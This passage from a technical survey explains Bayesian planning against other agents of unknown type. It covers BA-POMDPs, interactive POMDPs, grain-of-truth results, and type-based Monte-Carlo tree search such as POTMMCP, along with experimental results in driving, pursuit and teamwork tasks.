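| What one observation changes | The estimate for one state and action | The weight of every type, and so the predictions for every state |
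| What the agent needs beforehand | The possible states and some starting counts | The list of types and, usually, the environment's dynamics |
| What the agent cannot see | The parameters | The type and, in many problems, what the other agent has seen and done |
| What happens if nobody foresaw the truth | The estimates approach the true frequencies, if these are fixed and the agent sees the states | The weight can settle on a wrong type |

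Some of these differences come from the choice of prior and would disappear with a different prior. An agent can use a list of candidate models for physics, as the robot's designers used one for the order of the tools, and it can learn a policy by counting the other agent's actions in each state. A prior that links states lets one observation of the environment affect many predictions, as in the infinite grid.

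Another agent's policy is harder to fold into the transition probabilities when that agent remembers and adapts. A driver may yield only if the agent yielded last time. The next state then depends on more than the cars' positions, so the simple folding sum no longer applies. If the agent sees everything the other driver sees, it can add the relevant history to the state. But it can't do this if the driver reacted to a pedestrian the agent could not see. With two actions and five possible observations per step, a driver can have any of a million histories after six steps, and a driver of a given type may act differently after each. Schwartz and Kurniawati, in *Bayes-Adaptive Monte-Carlo Planning for Type-Based Reasoning in Large Partially Observable Environments*, therefore keep a joint belief over the environment's state, the other agent's type and its history.

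If the agent sees the state and the other agent's actions, the planning problem still has the form of a BAMDP. A hyperstate consists of the state s and a belief b, which gives each type πₖ a weight bₖ. Zhu and Lin derive the Bellman equation

V(s, b) = maxₐ Σₖ bₖ Σₓ πₖ(x | s) [ R(s, a, x) + γ Σₛ′ T(s′ | s, a, x) V(s′, b′) ]

where b′ is the belief after the agent has seen the other agent choose x. Their version assumes types that react only to the current state, so it covers drivers with fixed habits but excludes drivers who learn. Solving the equation exactly is feasible only for tiny problems.

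Replacing b′ with b on the right-hand side reduces computation by freezing the belief during planning, which leaves an ordinary MDP. The agent still updates its belief after each real step and plans again. But with a frozen belief, the planner assigns no value to edging forward to find out whether the other driver brakes.

### One table of counts for both unknowns

An agent may know neither the environment's dynamics nor the other agents' policies. *Best Response Bayesian Reinforcement Learning for Multiagent Systems with State Uncertainty* (Oliehoek and Amato, 2014) extends folding to this case and to partial observability. Its best-response model describes the problem from the viewpoint of a single agent that tries to do as well as possible given how the others behave.

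The other agent has an internal state m, which can be its entire history or something more compact, such as its current position in a small program. Its policy π(x | m) selects an action, and an update rule β(m′ | m, x, y) changes its internal state after it has taken action x and received observation y. The planner treats the pair (s, m) as the hidden state of a POMDP. The probability that the pair changes to (s′, m′) while the planning agent takes action a and observes z is

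Σₓ Σ_y π(x | m) T(s′ | s, a, x) O(z, y | s′, a, x) β(m′ | m, x, y)

where O gives the probability of the two agents' observations.

If the agent knows all four factors, it can plan with this POMDP directly. If it doesn't, it can replace the whole sum with Dirichlet counts of how often (s, m) and a led to (s′, m′) and z, which makes the model a BA-POMDP. Oliehoek and Amato observed that the transition rule then no longer contains π or β. One table of counts therefore represents uncertainty about both the environment and the other agent's policy.

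The reward may still depend on what the other agent does. Oliehoek and Amato store the other agent's latest action in m, so the planner can look up the reward without knowing its policy.

This approach doesn't need a list of policies, but the designer must specify which internal states the other agent could have. It also has the weaknesses of folding. Starting counts can express knowledge about the dynamics, but the table doesn't separate physics from policy as the agent learns. As in any BA-POMDP, the belief may also settle on a wrong model.

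Oliehoek and Amato tested the model on a two-agent version of the Tiger problem, with episodes of three steps. Their planner used root sampling in an early form of the tree search that Katt, Oliehoek and Amato developed further in 2017. In the first test, the agent knew the other agent's policy but was unsure about the observation probabilities, and it came close to the optimal value of 5.19 within 250 episodes. In the second, the policy was unknown as well, and the agent came close to the optimal value of −0.28. The tests do not show how much harder the second problem was, because the other agent followed a sensible policy in the first test and only listened in the second.

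In a second task, the planning agent had to find the other agent and stay with it on a grid of only four cells. The other agent moved up, then left, and then stayed in the corner. The planning agent learned faster when it knew this policy, but the average value was still well below the optimum of 1.94 after 250 episodes of five steps. Learning the other agent's behavior from a table of counts requires combining information from many separate transitions, even though a person could describe that behavior in one sentence.

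Oliehoek and Amato also bounded the effect of getting the policy slightly wrong. If two policies of the other agent never differ by more than ε in the probability of any action, then the value of any fixed plan changes by at most

ε × |X| × γ/(1 − γ)² × the largest reward

over an unlimited horizon, where |X| is the number of actions the other agent has. For two actions, ε = 0.01, γ = 0.95 and a largest reward of 1, the bound is 7.6. Since a return cannot exceed 20 with these numbers, even an error of one percentage point leaves a loose guarantee. For the driver who yields 60% of the time instead of 90%, ε is 0.3 and the bound is 228, which guarantees nothing.

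When one planner controls a whole team, it chooses everyone's actions, so it has to learn only the environment's dynamics, not the other agents' policies. *Scalable Planning and Learning for Multiagent POMDPs*, by Amato and Oliehoek (2014), applies Bayesian learning to this case for teams whose members share all their observations. The planner must choose among all combinations of the members' actions, and ten members with three actions each have 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations. Amato and Oliehoek reduce this burden by splitting the value function into parts that each depend on only some of the agents. The method requires fast and reliable communication, so it cannot control agents outside the team, such as a stranger's car.

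### Agents that model each other

A list of types can come from an expert or from past data. An agent can also predict another agent's actions by working out what would be best for that other agent. *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings*, first published by Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi in 2005, introduced the interactive POMDP for this purpose. The agent keeps a belief over the physical state and over models of the other agents, and a model can include the other agent's own beliefs. In the driving example, the agent may consider whether the other driver thinks the agent is about to stop.

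These beliefs can nest without end, since the other driver may also be thinking about what the agent thinks. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi note that with infinite nesting, optimal solutions are computable only in the limit. In practice, designers limit the nesting to a fixed level. A level-0 driver has beliefs only about the physical state. A level-1 agent models a level-0 driver and solves that driver's planning problem to predict its actions. A level-2 agent does the same with a level-1 driver, so each additional level adds another nested planning problem.

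The interactive POMDP assumes the agent knows the transition and observation probabilities. Ng, Boakye and colleagues (2012) removed this assumption in *Bayes-Adaptive Interactive POMDPs* by adding counts to the hidden state. Their BA-IPOMDP has one table of counts for transitions and a separate table for each agent's observations. The agent must estimate the other agent's table without seeing what the other agent observed.

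In the BA-IPOMDP, the agent learns the environment's parameters by counting, but it predicts the other agent's actions by calculating which would be optimal under each model of that agent and assuming that it picks one of them at random. This assumption of rationality replaces the list of fixed policies. It lets the agent predict another agent that is learning, because the model of the other agent can contain counts that change. If the other agent doesn't optimize, the predictions can be wrong in every state at once, as with a bad list of types.

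There are many more possible hidden states than in a BA-POMDP. By Ng and colleagues' formulas, if a single learning agent has up to N augmented states, two similar agents at level 1 have up to N². In their version of the Tiger problem, which has two states and six observations, a single learner has up to 106,260 augmented states after 20 observations, and two agents have up to about 11.3 billion.

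Ng and colleagues approximated the belief with particles and looked only two steps ahead. In one test, an agent learned its observation probabilities while its opponent already knew the correct ones. With 4 particles, the learner averaged a reward of −15.9 per episode and used 0.22 seconds of computing time. With 16 particles, the average reward rose to −1.8 and the computing time to 4.53 seconds.

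When both agents learned, each earned less than agents that knew the true probabilities, but more than agents that kept the wrong ones. When a learning agent faced an opponent that knew the correct probabilities, it earned considerably less if it believed the opponent was learning too. Ng and colleagues explain that an agent listens more often when it thinks its opponent is inexperienced, and acts sooner when it thinks its opponent is an expert. These results come from a single small problem in which the agents learned 12 observation probabilities.

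### When the true policy is on the list

In 1993, Kalai and Lehrer gave the basic result about learning other players' policies, for games that the same players repeat forever. A player's predictions eventually become accurate if the player gives positive probability to every course of play that can actually occur. For a list of types, it is enough that the true type is on the list with a positive starting weight.

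*A Game-Theoretic Model and Best-Response Learning Method for Ad Hoc Coordination* (Albrecht and Ramamoorthy, 2013) builds a planner on this result. The planner combines a belief over types with the Bellman equation, so it accounts for how each action would change the belief. Albrecht and colleagues later extended the guarantee to games with changing states. For any positive ε, the planner's probability for any possible continuation of the game is eventually within a factor of 1 ± ε of the true probability.

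An agent can predict another agent's actions accurately without identifying its type. Albrecht and colleagues give an example with two types that cooperate as long as the agent does. If the agent ever defects, one type switches to permanent defection with probability 0.1 per round and the other with probability 0.5. An agent that always cooperates predicts both types perfectly but never learns which one it faces, so it never learns how dangerous it would be to defect.

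Learning can be fast if the list is good. In experiments on 78 two-player games with two actions per player, Albrecht and colleagues gave their planner ten types, including the true one. The planner often identified the true type within three to five rounds, and in most cases within 20.

Even so, the starting weights affected the planner's rewards long after it knew the type. Different weights led to different first moves, the other player adapted to those moves, and the two settled into different patterns of play. Planning far enough ahead reduced the effect, because the planner could find moves that led the other player to a better pattern. Smaller increases in how far it planned ahead sometimes made the effect larger.

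### When the true policy is missing or changes

The guarantee no longer applies if the other agent switches between types. Suppose one type always plays A, another always plays B, and the other agent picks one of the two types at random each round. Each type assigns probability zero to the action it never plays. Bayes' rule multiplies the probabilities of all observed actions, so once both actions have occurred, both types have zero weight and the posterior is undefined.

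Albrecht and colleagues examine a rule that adds these probabilities instead of multiplying them. It learns the correct proportions in this example, but it can be wrong about an agent that never switches. For the driver who yields 60% of the time, adding gives the considerate type a weight of 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.58. The predicted chance of yielding is then 0.58 × 0.9 + 0.42 × 0.1 ≈ 0.56, which is much closer to the true 0.6 than 0.9 is. But for a driver who really is considerate, the rule predicts only 0.76 instead of 0.9. Adding is guaranteed to find the right proportions if the types eventually stop acting randomly and stop choosing the same actions as each other.

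If the list leaves out the true policy, the damage depends on the task as well as on the size of the error. Albrecht and colleagues consider an agent that only needs to match the other player's action once. The other player alternates between left and right, starting with left. One list contains a type that always plays right and a type that repeats left, right, right. Both are wrong about half the time, yet the agent succeeds by the second round, when both correctly predict right. Another list contains only a type that alternates in the opposite order. With this list, the agent chooses wrongly in every round and always expects to succeed in the next one.

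The agent can test whether the types it assumes for the other agent fit that agent's behavior. A considerate driver should yield about 90 times in 100 meetings, with a standard deviation of 3, so 60 yields would be ten standard deviations below the expected number. Albrecht and colleagues developed an automatic test that compares the other agent's behavior with a type's predictions during the interaction.

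They also suggest including a method that learns the other agent's behavior from data as one of the types. For the driver, this could be a third, flexible type with an unknown yield rate, the same at all junctions, and a Beta(1,1) prior. If the three types start with equal weights, three yields in a row still raise the considerate type to 74%, so the agent keeps most of the benefit of the list. But after six yields in ten meetings, the flexible type has a weight of 89%. After 60 in 100, it is about four trillion times as probable as the considerate type, and the agent predicts a yield with probability of about 0.6. This works because a single fixed rate describes the driver well. A driver who adapts to the agent would require a type that adapts in the same way.

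### When the other agent is learning too

The type-based approach can handle another agent that learns, because a type may depend on the entire history and so can be a learning algorithm. Oliehoek and Amato note that their model can also represent a learning agent if the internal state is large enough to hold everything the algorithm remembers. The difficulty arises when both agents plan against each other. Each agent's list of types must then contain the other's policy, which is itself a best response to a list that must contain the first agent's policy.

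Game theorists say that a prior contains a grain of truth if it gives positive probability to the policies the other agents actually follow. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, illustrate this with the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players each choose to cooperate or defect, and each gains in that round by defecting. In their example, the list contains, for every time t, the policy that cooperates until t or until the other player defects, and then defects forever. It also contains the policy that defects only after the other player has.

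Once someone has defected, every policy on this list defects forever, so the best response is to defect as well. Before that, the best response is to cooperate until the other player seems likely to defect soon. This response is also on the list, so two Bayesian players who use the list can predict each other, and they end up either cooperating forever or defecting forever.

The list stops working if it also includes tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move. A player who has defected might do well to cooperate again, because a tit-for-tat player would then cooperate too. The best response may switch back and forth in ways that no policy on the list does, and adding that response can require adding yet another. Leike and colleagues remark that a Bayesian agent usually has to be more powerful than its environment, and two agents cannot each be more powerful than the other.

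Nachbar proved in 1997 that this difficulty is unavoidable for a broad class of lists. Matching pennies shows why. Two players each choose a side of a coin, and the first wins if the sides match, while the second wins if they differ. Suppose neither player randomizes and each has learned to predict the other. The player who is about to lose would switch, making the other player's prediction wrong. At least one of them must therefore fail to predict the other or fail to play a best response.

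Players can escape by randomizing, but a Bayesian player has a reason to randomize only if both sides seem exactly equally good. In 2001 Foster and Young used this fact to strengthen the objection. If the payoffs shift by small random amounts drawn from a continuous distribution, exact ties almost never occur, and the players fail to learn to predict each other.

Leike and colleagues nevertheless constructed a list that contains every computable policy and also the best responses to beliefs over the list. The construction relies on an imaginary device called a reflective oracle. A program can query the oracle about whether another program will output 1 with a probability above some number p, even if that other program also queries the oracle. If the true probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random. For example, a program could query whether it is more likely to output 1 or 0,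 and then output the opposite of the answer. Any definite answer would be false, but if the oracle gives each answer half the time, the program outputs each number half the time, and a random answer is allowed.

Nachbar's theorem does not apply to this list because some of its policies randomize in a way that no deterministic policy on the list can imitate. Foster and Young's objection does not apply because the payoffs must be computable, which rules out arbitrary real-valued changes, and because the oracle can make two actions exactly equal in value. A program can approximate a reflective oracle increasingly closely, but it cannot compute one or determine when the approximation is good enough.

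The 2016 paper also stated that Bayesian players with this list would satisfy Kalai and Lehrer's conditions, but did not fully prove it. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) supplied the proof. If the players know the game and repeat it forever, their play comes arbitrarily close to a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing only their own policy.

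Bayes-optimal play can fail when the players don't know the game, even if their priors give the truth some weight (a "grain of truth"). Leike and colleagues describe two players who are playing matching pennies without knowing it. The first repeats heads, heads, tails and wins 2/3 of the rounds, while the second always plays heads and wins 1/3. The first could win every round by always playing heads, but under each player's prior, any change of policy would very probably lead to zero reward forever. So neither ever tries anything else, and they never collect the evidence that would correct their priors.

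Posterior sampling avoids this trap because it keeps acting on models that the agent considers unlikely. Leike and colleagues proved that if all players use it with the researchers' class of environments, the probability that each plays a near-best response approaches 1. The theorem gives no rate of convergence, and it doesn't cover situations that the players never reach.

All of these results require every player to use the same oracle. Wyeth and colleagues find this requirement hard to justify in general, but suggest it might be reasonable for members of a common culture or parts of a single mind.

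## How does a planner search when another agent's policy is unknown?

An agent with a list of types can plan with the kind of tree search that POMCP uses for hidden states. Each simulation then needs a guess at the other agent's policy and at everything that agent has seen and done so far. Schwartz and Kurniawati built such a planner in 2023, BAPOSGMCP (Bayes-adaptive partially observable stochastic game Monte-Carlo planning). *Combining a Meta-Policy and Monte-Carlo Planning for Scalable Type-Based Reasoning* (Schwartz, Kurniawati and Hutter, 2023) later expanded the work, adding a convergence proof and a comparison with a rival planner. Its version, POTMMCP (partially observable type-based meta Monte-Carlo planning), works in nearly the same way as BAPOSGMCP.

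### Particles with a policy and a history

In the driving example, suppose the planner sees the other car only when it is nearby and never sees what the other driver sees. The other driver has too many possible histories for the planner to maintain an exact belief, so it keeps a sample of particles. In both planners, each particle holds a state s, a policy π for the other agent and that agent's history g. For example, one particle might combine a position for the other car with the considerate policy and a history in which the driver has just braked for a pedestrian.

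If (s, π, g) is the hidden state, the planner faces an ordinary POMDP. Unlike the counts in BA-POMCP's particles, which change with experience, π stays fixed. The planner already knows the environment's dynamics, and it learns by keeping the policies and histories that fit its observations.

Each node of the search tree represents one history h of the planner's own actions and observations. A simulation starts by drawing a particle (s, π, g) from the current belief, where s is the state, π is the other agent's policy and g is the other agent's history. At each node, the search chooses the planner's action a using the PUCT rule and samples the other agent's action x with probability π(x | g). A simulator takes s, a and x and returns the next state, a reward and an observation for each agent. The search adds x and the other agent's observation to g and keeps π fixed. It then uses a and the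 planner's observation to move to the next node, where it stores the updated particle. When the simulation reaches a history outside the tree, the search adds a node, estimates its value and updates the counts and averages along the path.

When the planning time runs out, the agent takes the most visited action. It then receives a real observation, and the particles stored in the matching node below the root become the new belief. Rejection sampling adds more particles if there are too few.

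As in BAMCP, the other driver's simulated actions sort the particles into different nodes, because PUCT chooses the planner's actions without using the policy in the current particle. Considerate drivers yield more often, so nodes that follow a yield receive a larger share of particles with the considerate policy.

This works only if each simulation keeps the same opponent policy throughout. *Where Planning Changes the Outcome of Orbital Games* (2026), a paper on spacecraft that chase or evade each other, uses a search that draws a new policy for the opponent at every step. The pursuer's search considers two evader policies, coasting and fleeing. If it draws one with equal probability at each step, ten coasting steps in a row have a probability of 1/1,024, and the eleventh is still equally likely to be coasting or fleeing. If it draws one policy per simulation, the probability is 1/2, and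 the search then predicts that the evader will keep coasting.

### Steering the search with PUCT

PUCT gives each action a weight P(a | h) that comes from a guiding policy. In POTMMCP, it selects the action that maximizes

Q(h, a) + c × [ (1 − λ) P(a | h) + λ/|A| ] × √N(h) / (1 + N(h, a))

where |A| is the number of actions. The constant λ mixes in a uniform distribution, so that every action keeps some weight even if the guide rules it out. Schwartz and colleagues used c = 1.25 and λ = 0.5.

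In the earlier example, a node has 100 simulations, of which 80 tried one action with an average return of 0.6 and 20 tried another with an average of 0.5. UCT would try the second action next. If the guide gives the first action a weight of 0.9, PUCT scores the actions 0.71 and 0.68 and stays with the first. If the guide gives 0.9 to the second action, the scores are 0.65 and 0.92, and PUCT chooses the second. The search therefore wastes many more simulations with a bad guide than with a good one.

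AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, trains a neural network to guide its search. Schwartz and Kurniawati wanted to avoid this because any change to the list of the other agent's possible types would require more training.

### A guide from a payoff table

Their guide uses policies that the planner already has. In a symmetric environment, where all agents have the same role, the types on the list can also serve as the planner's replies. Otherwise the planner needs a separate set of replies. Before the first real episode, Schwartz and Kurniawati play every reply against every type for 1,000 episodes and enter the average return in a payoff table U. A softmax formula turns the table into a probability of choosing reply i against type k:

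σ(i | k) = exp(U(i, k)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(U(j, k)/τ)

Suppose an episode is a single meeting with a driver who is either considerate or pushy, and the planner can reply by going or waiting. With the earlier numbers, going earns 0.5 on average against the considerate driver and −3.5 against the pushy one, while waiting always earns 0. At τ = 0.25, the value used in the experiments, a planner following the formula goes 88% of the time against the considerate driver and almost never against the pushy one. As τ approaches zero, the planner becomes greedy, always choosing the best reply in the table. A very large τ makes all replies equally likely.

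The planner doesn't know the type, so the guide should reflect its belief at each node. If b(πₖ | h) is the probability of type k at that node and ρᵢ is the i-th reply, the weight should be

P(a | h) = Σₖ b(πₖ | h) Σᵢ σ(i | k) ρᵢ(a | h)

Schwartz and colleagues approximate this sum with a running average. Each simulation draws a reply suited to the policy in its particle. When the simulation ends, the search moves P at every visited node toward that reply's action probabilities.

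AlphaZero calculates P only once per node, because a node in chess or Go is a fully visible position. In POTMMCP, a node represents a belief, and a new node contains a single particle. If the considerate type has a true probability of 10% at a node, the first particle will carry that type one time in ten, and the guide will then start out heavily weighted toward going. As more particles arrive, the weight on going approaches 0.1 × 0.88, about 0.09.

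Building the table takes time, but the planner can reuse it. With 15 policies on each side, there are 225 pairings, and the table takes 225,000 episodes. Each episode lasts less than a second in these environments, and different computers can run them in parallel. Adding a new type requires only 15 more pairings.

### Guidance that treats the type as known

Schwartz and Kurniawati point out that each reply in this guide is suited to a particular type, as if the planner would know the type after one more step. This flaw affects both the weights and the values of new nodes.

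Suppose the other agent has an 80% probability of being the considerate type. Going then earns 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.2 × 3.5 = −0.3 on average, so the planner should wait. A greedy guide still gives going a weight of 0.8, and posterior sampling has the same problem. This only delays the search, because the averages in the tree soon show that going loses.

The values of new nodes can mislead the search for longer. The planner gets each value from the reply's own value network, which was trained to predict returns against a particular opponent. Suppose the planner is approaching the junction and both types of driver are equally likely. It can slow down to look, which reduces its reward by 0.1 and reveals the type, or keep its speed and learn nothing. If it looks, it can go when the driver is considerate and wait otherwise, for an expected reward of 0.5 × 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.15. If it keeps its speed, going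 would give an average reward of −1.5, so its best option is to wait for a reward of 0, which is worse than looking.

If the tree ends right after this first choice and the guide is greedy, particles with the considerate driver get a value of 0.5 and the others get 0, whether or not the planner looked. Keeping speed then appears to be worth 0.25 and looking only 0.15, so the planner wrongly keeps its speed. The search gives no value to the information gained by looking because it computes these values as if the planner will know the driver's type either way.

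Adding one more level to the tree corrects the error. At the node that follows keeping speed, all particles then share the same averages for going and waiting, regardless of type. The value of that node falls to 0, and looking becomes the better choice. In general, the tree has to reach the decision that the information would change. Discounting helps little, since at γ = 0.99 an error 13 steps ahead still has 88% of its effect.

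Zhu and Lin call this shortcut by its usual name, QMDP. A QMDP planner computes the best action values for each type as if the type were known, then averages them according to its belief. *Efficient Adaptation in Mixed-Motive Environments via Hierarchical Opponent Modeling and Planning* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) does something similar for agents with unknown goals. Its planner samples a combination of goals, runs a complete tree search as if those goals were certain, repeats this for other combinations and averages the action values. In the junction example, this would give 0.25 for keeping speed and 0.15 for looking, no matter how long each search ran. POTMMCP avoids this problem by using a single tree for all types.

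Recent experiments confirm that the best reply to the most likely type of opponent can be a poor choice. In *Orchestrating Level-K Policies Against Unknown Opponents in Partially-Observable Dynamic Games*, Kalanther, Bharvirkar and colleagues (2026) trained pursuers to catch evaders of several levels of sophistication, with one response for each level. They then compared two methods of choosing a response when the level is unknown. The first estimates the level and plays the matching response, while the second uses reinforcement learning to learn which choice brings the highest return. The second method achieved higher returns, even after the researchers improved the first method's level estimates by training on histories that the second method produced. The second method often chose a response that did not match the evader's true level.

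Kalanther and colleagues give two reasons. Guessing the level wrong can do much more harm in one direction than in the other. Switching responses mid-episode can also put the new response in situations that were absent from its training, where it may act badly even if it is the right one for that evader. The second problem can also affect POTMMCP's value networks, but POTMMCP searches over individual actions, so it can choose actions that none of its replies would choose.

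In Schwartz and Kurniawati's own tests, the greedy guide never beat both the softmax and uniform guides. The softmax guide was the most reliable across environments. It also had the highest average in the later paper, though the difference was not statistically significant.

### What the convergence theorem requires

Schwartz and colleagues prove that the value at the root converges to within ε/(1 − γ) of the Bayes-optimal value as the number of simulations grows. With their settings of ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, this allows an error of 1, equal to the full reward for reaching the destination in their driving task. The error doesn't matter in their experiments because it comes from cutting off simulations after 459 steps, and no episode lasts longer than 100.

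The assumptions are more restrictive. The planner needs an exact simulator of the environment, a complete list of the policies the other agents might use, and the prior probability of each one. The other agents must also keep the same policies for the whole episode. "Bayes-optimal" here means optimal for this list and this prior, so the guarantee doesn't cover a policy outside the list. The theorem also assumes that the search samples from the exact belief at the root, but in practice the planner approximates that belief with a limited number of particles.

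The theorem gives the bias as O(log n / n), which can't be right for the PUCT rule above. If an action is worse than the best one by Δ, PUCT keeps trying it until its bonus has fallen to about Δ. With a mixed weight of w, that takes roughly cw√n/Δ trials. Each trial loses Δ, so the average over n simulations is biased low by about cw/√n. Shah and colleagues found the same 1/√n rate for polynomial bonuses. The O(log n / n) rate comes from Silver and Veness's analysis and a 2011 theorem by Christopher Rosin about a related rule with a logarithmic bonus.

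PUCT converges in the limit regardless of this rate, as long as λ is positive, because the earlier argument for UCT also applies to it.

### Driving, pursuit and hunting in teams

The main experiments used grid worlds in which each agent sees only its surroundings. In the driving task, cars have to reach their destinations without crashing. In pursuit-evasion, an evader tries to reach a safe place before a pursuer spots it. Each agent receives six bits of information per step, and the pursuer doesn't know which of several safe places the evader is heading for. In one version of predator-prey, two predators hunt three prey and must catch each one together. In the other, four predators hunt prey that each take three predators to catch. The four-predator version is the largest problem, with about 10¹⁴ states and 10⁸ observations.

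The other agents followed neural-network policies, which Schwartz and Kurniawati trained for about 10 million steps each. For driving and pursuit-evasion, they trained a level-0 policy against random play, a level-1 policy against level 0, and so on up to level 4. The other agent used one of levels 0 to 3, so the planner had a policy trained against each possible type. For predator-prey, they trained five separate teams, each made of copies of one policy, and the planner had to join a team without knowing which one it was. This is an ad hoc teamwork problem, in which an agent must cooperate with unfamiliar teammates without prior coordination.

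In the first paper, BAPOSGMCP improved as it ran more simulations, up to 1,000 per step in these tasks. In driving and pursuit-evasion, it approached the score of an agent that knew the type and played the best reply from the set. In predator-prey, a simplified version that kept a belief and followed the guide without search already brought a large improvement, because success there mostly means acting as the rest of the team does. In driving and pursuit-evasion, the same version did no better than picking one reply at the start of the episode. In pursuit-evasion, looking one step ahead improved the result, and the full tree improved it further.

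The second paper compared POTMMCP with a modified version of I-POMCP-PF, a planner for interactive POMDPs that Kakarlapudi and colleagues published in 2022. The original included communication between agents and had been tested only with a known type. Schwartz and colleagues removed the communication, added beliefs over types and used the same particle updates as in POTMMCP. Both planners had between 0.1 and 20 seconds per step.

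POTMMCP did better in every environment at equal planning time, and in two of them it matched the agent that knew the type. At 20 seconds per step, POTMMCP's tree was about 13 steps deep, compared with about 5 for I-POMCP-PF. The extra depth helped the evader most, which has to choose early among many long paths.

To find out where the advantage came from, Schwartz and colleagues also tested I-POMCP-PF with the values of new nodes taken from the guide's networks instead of from random rollouts, and it performed worse. I-POMCP-PF selects actions with a UCT-style bonus, and the networks' values for two actions are often almost equal. For example, reaching a reward of 1 one step later lowers its value only from 1 to 0.99. With I-POMCP-PF's constant of √2 and no noise in the returns, UCT would divide 1,000 simulations between two such actions about 530 to 470. With noise, it can easily select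 the worse action more often.

If the guide fully favors the better action, PUCT would give that action about 790 of 1,000 simulations. If the guide fully favored the worse action, the better one would get only about 300, and the search would need about 15,600 simulations before the better action became the most visited. POTMMCP therefore depends heavily on the quality of its guide when actions are close in value. A single policy from the set could guide the search as well as the payoff table did, but the best and worst single policies usually produced very different results, and there was no obvious way to tell in advance which would be best.

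Schwartz and colleagues also tested POTMMCP on driving and pursuit-evasion with 15 policies instead of four or five. It still improved with planning time and clearly beat an agent that picked a reply from the table without searching. Adding policies does not slow down a simulation, because each simulation uses only one policy for the other agents, but it does require more particles. The planner aimed for 100 particles per second of planning time, so with 0.1 seconds per step its belief could contain as few as 11 particles for 15 policies.

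Without a list of candidate policies, the particles would have to cover all possible policies. *Consistent Opponent Modeling in Imperfect-Information Games* (2025) addresses this case for two-player games in which the opponent's fixed strategy comes from a known continuous prior. Methods that represent the opponent by sampled strategies may need exponentially more samples as the game tree grows.

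### Good predictions about an unidentified agent

In the 2023 experiments on driving, pursuit-evasion and predator-prey, the planner assigned a rising probability to the other agent's true type during the episode, although on average it never reached 100%. The planner's predictions of the other agent's actions also improved.

The first paper included a fourth task, level-based foraging. Agents collect food on a grid, and an agent can pick up an item alone only if its level is at least as high as the item's. The other agent followed one of four hand-written policies. BAPOSGMCP never identified which one, but it predicted the other agent's actions about as well as in the other tasks.

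Schwartz and Kurniawati suggest that the four policies behaved too much alike to tell apart. Suppose one type of forager goes to the nearest food and another goes to the food with the lowest level. If the nearest item also has the lowest level, both types make the same move, so seeing it leaves a belief of 50% in each type unchanged. The planner can still predict the move, because both types would make it. When the two types would move differently, the planner may be too far away to see which move the forager makes.

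The planner doesn't need to identify the other agent's type if all the possible types would act alike in every situation the planner could bring about. If they differ in situations the planner avoids, it can miss a better plan, as the agent that always cooperates does in the earlier example.

More simulations usually made the beliefs more accurate, but in some environments accuracy fell at 1,000 simulations per step. Schwartz and Kurniawati trace this to a limit in their program. After each real step, it added one new particle for every 16 simulations, and it stopped checking new particles against the observation once it had rejected 1,000. If an observation has a probability of 1%, each match takes about 100 attempts. With 100 simulations, the program needed about six matches, or 600 attempts, which is within the limit. With 1,000 simulations, it needed about 62 matches, or 6,200 attempts,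 so it added most of the new particles without checking them.

### Type-based planning since 2024

The traditional approach to ad hoc teamwork is Bayesian updating over a list of teammate types, according to *Learning When to Cooperate Under Heterogeneous Goals* (2026). *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026) reports that a dominant approach now is training an agent with a large and varied population of partners. Work on planning with types has continued.

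Zhu and Lin placed many type-based planners in one framework in 2025. A planner in this framework first looks ahead n steps while updating its belief, then m steps with the belief frozen, and finally estimates the value of the steps after that. An unlimited n gives the Bayes-optimal plan. If n and m are both zero, the planner uses only the value estimate, and one choice of estimate gives QMDP. POTMMCP updates its belief throughout the search tree and uses its value networks to estimate the value beyond the tree.

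They tested 13 planners on a routing task in which one agent must cross a grid without hitting others whose goals it doesn't know. Every agent's position and moves are visible, unlike in Schwartz and Kurniawati's tasks. The table shows the average path length (lower is better) for four of the planners. A collision counts as the maximum length for that grid, which was 48 steps with four agents, 144 with 20 and 256 with 50. "Ordinary" opponents mostly head for their own goals, and "chasing" ones sometimes go after the planning agent.

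| Agents and opponents | Shortest path, ignoring others | Enhanced safe agent | Full-width search | MCTS with PUCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, ordinary | 7.25 | 4.95 | 4.74 | 5.47 |
| 2, chasing | 12.33 | 5.18 | 5.32 | 6.93 |
| 4, ordinary | 13.40 | 8.44 | 8.26 | 11.71 |
| 4, chasing | 20.89 | 11.76 | 13.65 | 18.54 |
| 20, ordinary | 88.45 | 35.52 | – | 56.04 |
| 20, chasing | 96.27 | 40.62 | – | 64.02 |
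| 50, ordinary | 182.01 | 74.60 | – | 119.26 |
| 50, chasing | 193.73 | 79.84 | – | 132.87 |

The enhanced safe agent looks only one step ahead. It rules out any move that could end in a collision, whatever the others do, and then takes the remaining move that brings it closest to its goal. If another agent has stood still for long enough, it treats that agent as an obstacle and goes around. Full-width search, which examines every combination of moves, did slightly better against ordinary opponents in small groups, but it was infeasible with 20 agents because there are about 10¹⁴ combinations per step. MCTS could still run with 20 agents, but it lost to the safe agent in every row of the results table.

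Every opponent type on the planner's list heads for a fixed goal, with occasional random moves. Chasing opponents don't fit any of these types, so the tree search planned against the wrong ones. The safe agent doesn't depend on predicting what others will do. The task also favors caution, because a collision carries a large penalty and looking one step ahead prevents most collisions. A predator that must close in on prey with its teammates has no such simple rule. Zhu and Lin's tree search got its guide from a program that computes collision-free routes for everyone, assuming the others will follow them. The results therefore don't show how well a guide based on a payoff table would have worked.

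POTMMCP and the planners of Zhu and Lin all need a simulator. *RecBayes* (Ribeiro, Oren and colleagues, 2025) removes this requirement for agents that join a known team. The agent first practices with each team and task, learning a separate policy for each combination and recording its own actions and observations. Even in practice, it never sees the environment's full state or its teammates' actions. A recurrent neural network, which processes a sequence step by step, then learns to identify the team and task from this record. When the agent joins a team, it uses the network's output in place of the posterior and mixes its trained policies in those proportions, without any tree search.

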